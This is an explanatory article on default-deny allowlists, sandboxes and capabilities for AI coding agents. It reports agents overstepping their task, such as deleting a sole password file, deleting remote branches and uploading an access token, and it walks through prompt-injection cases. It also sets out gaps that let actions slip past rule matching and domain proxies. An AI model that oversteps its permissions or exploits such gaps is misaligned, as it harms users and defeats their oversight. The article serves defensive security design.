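# Default-deny allowlists for AI agents and the pressure to make exceptions

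## What a default-deny list is and why agents are given one

A default-deny allowlist confines an AI agent to the tools and internet domains listed on it. The user, or an employer's security staff, writes the list, and software that sits between the agent and the computer refuses everything else, which is what "default-deny" means. Each line of the list is called an entry. People give agents open-ended work and cannot list beforehand everything it will require, so sooner or later the agent needs something that isn't on the list, and the user comes under pressure to make an exception.

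### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal the user has set. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as running in a loop, in which the model requests a tool, reads the result, and makes the next request until it has finished. In the paper's example, a user wants to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a text file. The agent makes tool calls to search the mailbox, retrieve the messages and write the file. A model on its own produces only text and needs tool calls to act on anything else, so the tool call is the natural place to put a check.

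Much of the research concerns coding agents, which work on a programmer's machine. They read and edit source files, run tests and shell commands, and download packages (ready-made software that other programs depend on). *Lingering Authority* (2026) observes that these agents often start with more authority than the task needs.

### Prompt injection and overreach

One reason to confine an agent is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to turn it against its user's wishes. The user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists project files, source code comments and tool output among the places where a coding agent can encounter such instructions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported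 case on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

Training the model to ignore instructions it comes across is not a complete defence against prompt injection, because agents need some of them, such as a tool's documentation, to do their work. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that if a model correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. A default-deny list works without recognising the injection. If planted text instructs the agent to send a file to a domain that is not on the list, the call fails even if the text persuaded the model. The list does not block calls to domains that are on it.

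The other reason is overreach, which is when an agent goes beyond what the user's task authorised without any attacker being involved. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Overeager Coding Agents*. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents they tested destroyed the password file.

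Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. *SNARE* (2026) reports an overall rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs. Both teams built their scenarios to provoke overreach, so these are not rates for ordinary work. Qu and colleagues also kept only the scenarios in which a scripted reckless agent fell into more traps than a scripted careful one.

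Qu and colleagues also tested Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent never overreached when the prompt included that passage, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when it was removed. Users rarely write such a passage, so the agent has to guess where its task ends.

Evidence from real work is thinner. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) mentions an internal log of incidents in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise these incidents, since it was introducing a feature meant to stop such actions, and it doesn't say how often they happen. It also lists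 honest mistakes and a model with its own goals as causes of dangerous actions, and argues that blocking the action is the right defence in every case. Much of the appeal of an allowlist is that it can block an action without anyone having to know why the agent attempted it.

### Default-deny and its opposite

The obvious alternative is a blocklist, which names what the agent may not do and permits the rest. Its author has to foresee every harmful action. Blocking a known malicious domain doesn't stop the agent from reaching one that an attacker registers this morning, and blocking the delete command doesn't stop it from running a short script with the same effect. Whoever writes an allowlist has to foresee every useful action, which is no easier. But when an allowlist omits something useful, some work stops and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a blocklist may stay open until somebody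 exploits it.

The preference for default-deny is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that security engineers still teach. One of them, fail-safe defaults, bases access decisions on "permission rather than exclusion", so that "the default situation is lack of access". *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

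Their principle of least privilege limits how much access is granted. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The two principles are easy to confuse, but a list can satisfy one while breaching the other. For example, an allowlist with a single entry that permits every domain ending in ".com" is still default-deny, but it restricts almost nothing.

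*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes both principles, complains that coding agents routinely invert the default. Once installed, they inherit the user's own access to files, passwords and the network, and then read untrusted text as though it were harmless data. A default-deny list is an attempt to turn this the right way up again. (Lists are not the only instrument. A capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, can serve the same principles.)

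Psychological acceptability, another of the eight principles, is in tension with default deny because it says protection should not make a system much harder to use. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for this principle, which is that people tend to disable overly burdensome mechanisms or not adopt them at all.

### Least privilege when the job keeps changing

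Least privilege requires someone to know what the job is. This is roughly true of a phone app, which has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and an analyst can compare them with the code. An agent has no fixed program to inspect. It works from a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write anything.

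An agent can have far more access than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common kind of access token. The token makes about 40 tools available in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can write. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. A token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack on private repositories described above, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

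A fixed allowlist may also grant access for longer than the agent needs it. *Lingering Authority* describes a task in which the agent needs a certain file for only one phase, but the list may leave that file accessible for the whole run.

### Tightness, and two ways to get a list wrong

A list's tightness is how closely its permissions match what the work needs. A loose list permits much that the work never needs. A list can also refuse actions that the work does need, and one list can have both faults. Language models make both mistakes when they decide what an agent may do. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduced a test of 120 terminal tasks in which a model must specify which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models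 both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not need.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, have turned the two errors into measurements. They take tasks with a known solution, generate possible tool calls at each step, label each call by whether the task needs it, and ask the defence whether it would let the call through. Under-provision is the share of required calls that the defence denies. Over-privilege leakage is the share of unneeded calls that it allows, with each call weighted by the harm it could do:

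$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{weight of the unneeded calls allowed}}{\text{weight of all the unneeded calls offered}}$$

A stray read that affects nobody else has weight 1, and an irreversible action that touches money or a third party has weight 27. Suppose a defence faces two stray reads and one payment to a stranger, for a total weight of 29. If it allows both reads and stops the payment, leakage is 2/29, or about 7%. If it stops the reads and allows the payment, it makes fewer mistakes, but leakage is 27/29, or about 93%.

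Leakage and task completion need to be measured together, because a defence can eliminate leakage by denying everything or avoid blocking any task by allowing everything. A tighter defence does not always complete fewer tasks. Of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested, two had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the tighter one completed more tasks, by 37 percentage points. Which actions a defence refuses seems to matter more than how many it refuses. However, the measurement depends on having a worked solution for each task, which a person writing an allowlist for next week's work does not have.

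### Why people notice only one of the errors

A wrongful refusal interrupts the task. The download fails, the agent reports that it cannot continue or a question appears on the screen, and the user knows what is missing and who wants it. An unneeded permission doesn't affect the task, so the user learns of it only if an attacker or an overreaching agent uses it.

Older systems show how many unneeded permissions can build up in this way. Parkinson and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis of cloud systems which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft published the analysis alongside an announcement of its own security features. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. They argue that unneeded permissions persist because their holders never use most of them.

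Finding an unneeded permission therefore takes a deliberate experiment. For coding agents, *Aletheia* (2026) describes running a task with all the requested permissions, removing one, and running the task again with the same instructions to see whether the result still passes its tests. A list of 40 permissions would need 41 runs for one task, so hardly any user will do this by hand.

However, an agent that is refused an action may change its plan and finish the work another way, as *Aletheia* notes, and the user may then never hear of the refusal. People notice the refusals that stop the agent or make it ask the user. They may also feel in control even when the boundary is loose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reported high control under all three designs tested, including the one in which their own saved policies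 blocked less overreach. The study simulated a day with nothing real at stake, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

### A failing test and a missing package

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. Her allowlist lets the agent read and edit the project's files, run its tests, and download from the public index that supplies most of the project's packages. The agent runs the test, and the error message shows that a package is missing. The package is not on the public index, and its maintainer distributes it from a separate domain that is not on the allowlist.

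Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated space for running tools, as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability must be configured and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's auto mode, which lets a model approve or block actions in the user's place, makes a default exception for packages already declared in the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies. In this example the manifest does not mention the package, so no such exception applies.

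What follows has five steps:

1. Refusal: the software blocks the download.
2. Request: the agent, or the program around it, asks for an exception, usually through a permission prompt, a question put to the user while the agent works.
3. Decision: the developer says yes or no. By Anthropic's count, users of Claude Code accept 93% of such prompts.
4. Saved rule: if she said yes, she may also save her answer for the future.
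5. Later review: she or somebody else looks at the list again and decides whether the new entry should stay.

An exception is permission for something the list does not cover, and the developer can grant it through a one-time approval or a standing rule. With a one-time approval, the agent downloads the package and the list stays the same. If the agent later requests something else from the same domain, the software refuses again and prompts her. A standing rule is a saved instruction to allow, deny or ask about later requests of the same kind. A saved "allow" adds an entry to the allowlist.

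Whether the developer approves only this download or saves a rule that allows the whole domain, the package arrives and the agent can continue the test. But the saved rule also allows other packages from that domain, in tasks she has not thought of yet, and it allows downloads prompted by a planted instruction as well as those she wants.

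## How lists of tools and domains are enforced

The developer's agent has to pass two separate checks before it gets the missing package. The first is the tool check. When the agent asks to run an install command, the program around the model compares the command's text with a list of rules before anything runs. If the command runs and tries to open a connection, other software compares the domain with a list of permitted domains. This domain check applies to a running program, which may do things that nobody could have predicted from the request.

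### Matching a tool call against the rules

Each of Claude Code's rules names a tool, and most add a pattern that limits which uses of the tool the rule covers. For example, `Bash(git log *)` applies to Bash, the shell that runs typed commands. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers every command beginning with "git log", which displays a project's history. The user puts each rule in one of three groups. Allow rules let matching calls run without a prompt, ask rules bring up a permission prompt, and deny rules block the calls.

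Claude Code checks the groups of rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents as deny, then ask, then allow. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a rule in a later group is more specific. Suppose a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. The listing command matches both rules, but Claude Code reaches the deny rule first and refuses. The user can make an exception to a deny rule only by narrowing the deny rule itself.

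A single shell line can chain several commands. Claude Code splits the line into its separate commands and runs it without a prompt only if every part has permission. If the developer has allowed her test command and the agent chains a delete command to it, the rule for the tests does not permit the deletion. Deny and ask rules apply if any part matches, even a part nested inside another. Claude Code prompts the user when it cannot parse a line or the line is longer than 10,000 characters.

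Anthropic also made deny rules apply more readily than allow rules in other parts of the matching. An allow rule applies to a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, only if the rule covers both the link and the file it points to. A deny rule applies if it covers either. Claude Code also reads rules from a settings file in the project folder, which someone else may have written. It applies that file's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user confirms that she trusts the folder. Otherwise an attacker could publish a project that came with its own permissions.

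However, users can install add-ons, known as mods, that respond to permission checks. On a machine without an organisation's settings or login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

### When no rule matches

Under strict default-deny, a call that matches no rule fails. In Claude Code's Manual mode, such a call usually waits for the user's approval, so "default-ask" would be a more accurate name. Anthropic lists shell commands and file changes among the actions that need approval, though a fixed set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search text, run without it. Since users accept nearly all approval prompts, an unlisted call will usually go ahead.

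The user can change what happens to unlisted calls without editing the list. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would otherwise have led to a prompt, which makes the list a strict allowlist. In bypassPermissions mode, it runs those calls without asking, so the same list restricts hardly anything. Anthropic advises using bypassPermissions only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage.

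When a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context, so the model doesn't try to call it. The rule therefore produces no refusals, and so no requests for an exception. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks only the calls that match.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, either in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code passes to the model. Anthropic says these instructions influence what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. The two are kept separate because prompt injection may lead the model to ignore a prohibition in its prompt. The matching program only compares strings, so persuasive text on a web page does not affect it.

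Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, also argues that limits should be in code rather than in the model's reasoning. He writes about agents that operate a web browser, and argues that detecting attacks is not enough when an agent has access to email and banking. He describes attacks that the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Hidden text on a page led the agent to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email when the user had only asked for a summary. Vardanyan runs a company that makes a browser agent, and his evidence is a year of operating it. He doesn't compare agents with and without coded limits.

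A check outside the model can still fail if the agent's tools can reach it. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit files could edit the file that holds its own rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox that Claude Code offers for shell commands blocks all writes to Claude Code's settings files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a related precaution in Hermes, an open-source agent. Hermes reads the switch that turns off its prompts only once, at start-up, so that a planted instruction cannot change it later.

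### Codex and OpenCode

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares the first words of a command with each rule's pattern. A rule can allow, prompt or forbid, and if several rules match, the strictest decision applies, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. This has the same effect as Claude Code's order, but the products differ in what "allow" grants.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, where they can change files only in the project folder and some temporary folders. A command that matches no rule can still run in the sandbox, while one that matches an allow rule can run outside it without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allowed command normally stays in the sandbox if the user has turned sandboxing on. A user who copied her allowlist entries from Claude Code to Codex could therefore grant much more access than she had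 before.

Codex also splits command lines in fewer cases. It splits a chain of commands written in plain words, so a rule that allows adding files to a project's history does not allow a deletion chained to it. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex treats it as a single command, and a rule for one of its parts will not match. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these when it loads the rule, which is an easy way to catch a pattern that is broader than intended.

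OpenCode, an open-source agent, allows most actions by default. The July 2026 version that Barbaste and colleagues read allowed everything inside the project and asked for approval only in a few cases, such as when a call involved a path outside the project or a file of the kind that usually holds passwords, or when the agent repeated the same call over and over. OpenCode has since become more permissive. According to its *Permissions* page, the agent now reads and edits files outside the project without a prompt. It also asks before reading password files, which an earlier edition of the documentation had it refuse to read. A call that matches no rule would lead to a prompt, but the built-in policy opens with a rule that allows every action on every resource, so every call matches.

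In OpenCode, the last matching rule applies, whatever kind it is. If one rule asks before any git command and a later one allows `git status`, which only reports the state of a project, OpenCode runs `git status` without a prompt, whereas Claude Code and Codex prompt for it every time. OpenCode's order makes exceptions easy to write, but it also makes mistakes easy, because a broad allow rule at the end of the file overrides the prohibitions above it.

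| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which matching rule wins | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest | The last |
| What happens to an unlisted shell command | Prompt, unless it only reads (Manual mode) | Runs inside the sandbox | Runs, because the built-in policy allows everything |
| Isolation by the operating system | Optional | On by default | None |

Barbaste and colleagues describe how the agents work but do not rank them or test them against attacks. For Claude Code, they relied on a circulating copy of the source code.

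### What the text of a command leaves open

Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule matches the command as the model usually writes it and the same program can start in other ways. Patterns that try to control a command's arguments are even weaker. A rule meant to restrict a download command to one website will miss ordinary variations in how people write the address, and it can't stop a site from redirecting the request elsewhere. Anthropic suggests denying the download commands altogether and giving the agent a separate tool for fetching pages, whose rules compare only the host name.

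Rules about files have a similar gap. A rule that denies access to a password file stops Claude Code's own file tools and the common shell commands that name the file, but not a script that opens the file directly.

In *Sandlock*, a paper on their sandbox of the same name, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that matching program names cannot contain hostile code, because the code can rename the program or reimplement it. Their sandbox does check command names, but only for signs that the work has entered a riskier phase, at which point it can cut off the network.

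These gaps do more harm in a permissive system than in a restrictive one. An allow rule that does not match an unusual form of a harmless command causes an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule does not match an unusual form of a harmful command, the outcome depends on the default. Claude Code in Manual mode will probably prompt the user, while OpenCode with its built-in policy will run the command.

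Even when a command exactly matches an entry on the allowlist, the program it starts can do harm. The command that runs a project's tests is the same whether the tests add up numbers or upload the contents of the disk. Preventing the upload requires restricting the program while it runs.

### One connection through the sandbox

When the developer's agent runs the install command with Claude Code's sandbox on, the operating system starts the installer as a restricted process. On a Mac the restriction comes from a built-in framework, Seatbelt, and on Linux from a tool named bubblewrap. The installer has no direct route to the internet. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes, its only way out is a local channel to a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and runs outside the sandbox. The connection then proceeds as follows:

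1. The installer gives the proxy the name of the host it wants, in this case the package maintainer's domain.
2. The proxy compares that name with the allowlist. The list starts out empty.
3. If it finds no match, the software prompts the developer. If she agrees, Claude Code adds the domain to the list. (An organisation can have unlisted domains fail without a prompt.)
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the data back and forth. Most of this traffic is encrypted, and the proxy does not decrypt it.

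Installing a package often starts other programs, including scripts that came with the package. The operating system applies the same limits to all of these child processes, regardless of their name or author. The tool check approves only the text of the install command and can't limit the programs that command starts.

Whether an allowlist entry covers subdomains depends on how it is written. In Claude Code's page-fetching rules, an entry for example.com covers only that host, and a separate wildcard entry covers subdomains such as api.example.com. Codex has one wildcard for subdomains alone and another for the domain and its subdomains. A user who gets this wrong will either get unexpected refusals or permit hosts she never considered.

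Checking a domain name also doesn't guarantee where the data goes, because computers connect to numerical addresses and the domain's owner decides which address the name leads to. A name could lead to a harmless address during the check and to a machine on the user's private network a moment later. Codex looks up each name and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that reduces the risk without removing it. Sandlock looks up every name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using the result. A wildcard has no single address to look up, so Sandlock doesn't support wildcard entries.

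Network and file controls depend on each other. Anthropic argues that an agent with free network access could send out the user's access keys, and that an agent with free file access could tamper with the system to gain network access. By default, commands in Anthropic's sandbox can write only within the project's folder but can read nearly the whole computer, including the files where developers commonly keep access keys. Unless the user also blocks access to those files, the list of allowed domains is the main safeguard against an agent sending out their contents.

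### Ways around the sandbox that the products themselves provide

Some software does not work inside a sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude Code lets the agent ask to run it again outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's approval. This is a much larger exception than adding a domain to the allowlist. Suppose a developer is installing a package, and the installer needs to reach the maintainer's domain. Either exception would let the installation finish, but adding the domain gives the installer only one more destination, while running it outside the sandbox removes the sandbox's network and file limits for as long as it runs. Users can turn off the option to retry outside the sandbox.

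A sandbox may also fail to start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code then shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would stop instead. Anthropic provides a setting for this, intended for organisations that require the sandbox.

Codex is stricter by default, with the network off. One setting turns on the network, and another turns on the proxy that enforces the domain list. If the user turns on only the network, commands can reach any host. With both on, commands can't reach any host until the user adds entries to the list.

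The sandbox also covers only part of what an agent does. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the programs they start. File-editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop.

Many agents have no such isolation. Of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, five had none built in, and a sixth, Hermes, had none when it ran directly on the user's machine. The researchers conclude that a sandbox takes several thousand lines of code to build, and that developers leave it out by choice, not because of a project's size. The developers of Pi, one of the five, defend their choice on security grounds, arguing that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

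### How many prompts a sandbox saves

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without approval, with a few exceptions such as deleting the user's home directory, and Claude Code asks the user mainly when a command needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

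Anthropic published the figure in its announcement of the feature, without giving the number of users, the period, or how it made the comparison. Its staff are also unlikely to be typical users. The announcement says the reduction was achieved "safely" but gives no measurement of safety. A large reduction is still plausible, because so many programming commands touch only the project's own files.

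The remaining prompts will probably be more often about new domains and commands that need to leave the sandbox, so a careless "yes" may matter more than it did before. Some of the dropped prompts may also have been useful. In auto-allow mode, a shell command can change files in the project without a prompt, even where Claude Code would have asked before making the same change with its editing tool. The sandbox guards against damage outside the project and against data leaving the machine, so it would not protect the password file in the scenario from Qu and colleagues if the folder were part of the project.

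### Entries that permit more than they seem to

An interpreter, such as Python, is a program that runs other programs from their text. An entry that allows every command beginning with "python" therefore allows the agent to run any Python program, including one it has just written, and a Python program can do almost anything a computer can do.

Some other commands can also start other programs, though they don't look like interpreters. Environment runners, for example, set up the right versions of a programmer's tools and then run whatever command follows. Anthropic warns that an allow rule with a wildcard after the runner's name also covers a command that deletes the whole folder. It recommends writing a separate rule for each inner command, with the runner included. A rule that allows every git command is also broader than it appears, because git has an option that makes it start another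 program. Claude Code therefore displays a warning when an allow rule has its wildcard before the word that identifies the operation, such as "log" or "push".

OpenCode tries to avoid overly broad entries with a dictionary that records how many words are needed to identify each of about 130 commands. The number for git is two, so when a user saves an approval for a commit, the entry covers `git commit` but not other git commands.

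However, careful patterns cannot remove the problem from programming work. The developer's allowlist lets the agent edit the project's files and run its tests. Neither entry includes an interpreter, but tests are programs, so the agent can write any code into a test file and run it. The agent needs both permissions to repair the failing test, so the list is about as tight as the task permits, yet it still allows almost any program to run. Only the sandbox, if there is one, limits what that program can do.

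An entry written for one check can also apply to another. In Claude Code, a rule that lets the page-fetching tool read a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's allowlist. A user who adds such a rule so the agent can read a website's documentation also lets every sandboxed program connect to that site and send data to it.

Domains raise a different difficulty because many are shared by unrelated users. GitHub holds the developer's own repositories, the packages she relies on, and the repositories of anyone else who opens an account, possibly an attacker. An entry for github.com permits downloads from and uploads to all of them. The proxy cannot tell them apart because the repository's name is encrypted. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com "can create paths for data exfiltration". The attack on private repositories that Parkinson and colleagues cite took place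 entirely on GitHub, so a domain list that included GitHub would not have stopped it.

Encrypted traffic creates a second weakness because the proxy relies on the host name that the program inside the sandbox supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that the program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one.

Both weaknesses would shrink if the proxy could read the requests. Wang and Zheng argue that useful rules for agents often have to specify the host, the path on that host, and the method, which distinguishes fetching from sending. With such rules, the developer could let her agent fetch from one repository and upload nowhere. Sandlock supports them, and Anthropic lets users substitute their own proxy, which can do the same. For encrypted traffic, the user must first install a certificate that allows the proxy to decrypt it. The proxy then handles passwords and private data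 unencrypted. The detailed rules also require someone to write and maintain a much longer list.

Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. He and Zheng mainly report results on speed, such as a start-up delay of about 5 milliseconds, and they describe the evaluation as preliminary. It shows that fine-grained rules need not slow an agent down. Speed tests can't measure how many attacks such rules stop or how much wanted work they block.

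### What happened to host lists on the web

Web developers had already tried to secure web pages with a list of trusted hosts. Content Security Policy is a browser feature designed to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script to run inside someone else's web page. In its original form, the website sends the browser a list of hosts, and the browser refuses to load scripts from anywhere else. This is a default-deny allowlist of domains, enforced by the browser instead of a proxy.

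In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google examined how websites used Content Security Policy (CSP). They searched Google's index of about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct policies on 1,680,867 hosts. Of the policies that tried to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective.

Much of this failure came from websites in effect switching off the protection, rather than from the lists themselves. In 90.63% of the policies, the website permitted either scripts written directly into the page, which is where an attacker would put one, or scripts from any host. The other 9.37% were stricter, but attackers could still get past at least 51.05% of those because of subtler misconfigurations or hosts on the list.

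Weaknesses in the allowed hosts themselves are more relevant to agents. Weichselbaum and colleagues examined the 15 domains that websites most often trusted for scripts and found that 14 hosted something an attacker could use. As a result, attackers could get past the lists in 75.81% of distinct policies. Some of these legitimate domains offered a service that built part of its reply from the text of the request, so an attacker could put a script in the request and have the trusted host send it back. Others hosted a popular code library that would carry out instructions it found in the page. Website owners had trusted a whole host to get one file, which also gave permission to everything else on that host.

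An entry can become unsafe without anyone editing the list. Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass even apparently secure lists by registering listed domains that had expired or been misspelled.

These percentages don't apply to AI agents, because a browser policy restricts which scripts run in a page, while an agent's domain list restricts where programs may connect. But both lists assume that everything on a permitted host is safe, and that assumption is riskier for agents. A host on either list can deliver something harmful, such as planted instructions for an agent, but a host on an agent's list can also receive the user's files.

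Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that maintaining a secure list for a complex web application was not feasible in practice. They proposed replacing the lists with nonces, which the standard already supported. A nonce is an unguessable random value that the website generates each time it sends the page. The site puts the nonce in its policy and attaches it to each script that should run, and the browser runs only the scripts that carry it. An attacker who inserts a script does not know the nonce, so the browser does not run the script.

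Many legitimate scripts load others, which would not carry the nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues added a keyword, "strict-dynamic", that extends a trusted script's permission to the scripts it loads. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, already supported the keyword when they published, and they tested the approach on a popular web application. With a nonce, a script's permission depends on whether the website gave that particular script the token, rather than on which host it came from.

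## Capabilities: permission that comes with the resource

A nonce shows that the website approved a script, but the browser has to find the script by other means. A capability both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, so a program without a capability for a file cannot even request that file.

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), when several people's programs had begun to share one computer. In their design, each running program has its own set of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The operating system keeps the set where the program can't alter it, and the program refers to each capability by its position, as in "read from number 3". If the program has five capabilities, it can't reach a sixth object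 by supplying a different number.

An allowlist lets a program name any resource, and if the name is on the list, naming the resource is enough to act on it. *Authority Is Not a String* calls this ambient authority. An entry for github.com is a problem under this arrangement because the name covers far more than the user had in mind.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic argument for capabilities is a short paper by Norm Hardy, *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a commercial machine with many customers. The trouble arose as follows:

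1. The compiler kept statistics about its use in a system folder called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write there.
2. Customers could name a file in which the compiler would put debugging information.
3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. Customers had no permission to write to it.
4. A customer ran the compiler and gave the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system agreed, and the company lost its billing records.

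The operating system applied its rule correctly, but it received only a request from the compiler. The customer had chosen the file, and the compiler had supplied the authority. The compiler is the confused deputy of Hardy's title. Its programmers could have made it check the file names customers gave it, but they would have had to foresee every file a customer shouldn't reach through it.

With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler uses that capability to write the debugging information and a separate one to write its statistics. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so she can't make the compiler overwrite it, and the compiler doesn't need to check her permissions.

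Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give a modern version from Android phones, in which an app without location permission gets the user's location through the system's settings app. They show that the same thing can happen when one agent sends instructions to another that has more powerful tools. *Authority Is Not a String* finds the pattern inside a single coding agent. The program around the model has all the user's privileges, but the model chooses which file or command to use them on, and planted text can influence that choice.

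The comparison with the compiler is imperfect, though. The compiler could keep the customer's capability separate from its own because the two came from different parties and had different uses. An agent reads the user's request and the planted text together, then acts on its own plan. If its task requires one capability to read a private repository and another to write to a public one, an injected instruction can still lead it to copy the private files into the public repository. Capabilities would have prevented the GitHub attack described earlier only if the agent had never received one for the private repositories.

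### The file picker

Most computers already have a good way to give programs capabilities for documents. When a user clicks "Open" in a sandboxed word processor, the operating system draws the window that lists her files. The word processor cannot see that list. When she picks a file, the operating system gives the program access to only that file. She had to pick a file anyway, so the operating system doesn't need to ask whether the word processor may open it.

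Roesner, Kohno and colleagues generalised the idea in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). They wanted users to grant permission through things they already do in an app, instead of through prompts or a list accepted at installation. They proposed access control gadgets, buttons that an app places on its screen but the operating system draws and controls. For example, clicking a camera button in a chat app would both express the user's wish to take a picture and give the app access to the camera. The operating system has to make sure the click is genuine, since an app could otherwise disguise the button or click it itself.

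For anyone worried about permission prompts, the main attraction of capabilities is that picking a resource also grants access to it, so the program doesn't need a separate prompt. This works when the user picks a specific resource at the moment the program needs it. Some agent tasks meet this condition. For example, a user who wants a contract summarised can pick the contract, and the agent needs no other file.

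In many tasks, however, the user picks something too large. In the scenario from Qu and colleagues, the user wants a folder tidied, so she would naturally pick the folder, which contains the only copy of the passwords. In other tasks the user can't pick anything. Someone who asks an agent to find every email about an event doesn't know which emails those are, and is using the agent to avoid searching for them herself.

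### Capsicum

Capsicum shows that capabilities can work on an ordinary operating system. Watson, Anderson and colleagues described it in *Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX* (2010) and built it into FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a number called a file descriptor, which it uses to read or write the file. A descriptor is close to a capability because a program can't invent one, each one leads to a single open file, and one program can pass it to another. But a normal Unix program can also use a file's path to open any other file that its user could open.

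Capsicum removes that second route. A program can enter "capability mode", which it cannot leave, and from then on it can't open a file by its path or a network connection by its address. It can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives from other programs. Capsicum also lets a program restrict a descriptor, for instance to reading, before using it or passing it on. A descriptor for a folder lets its holder open the files in that folder and nothing above it.

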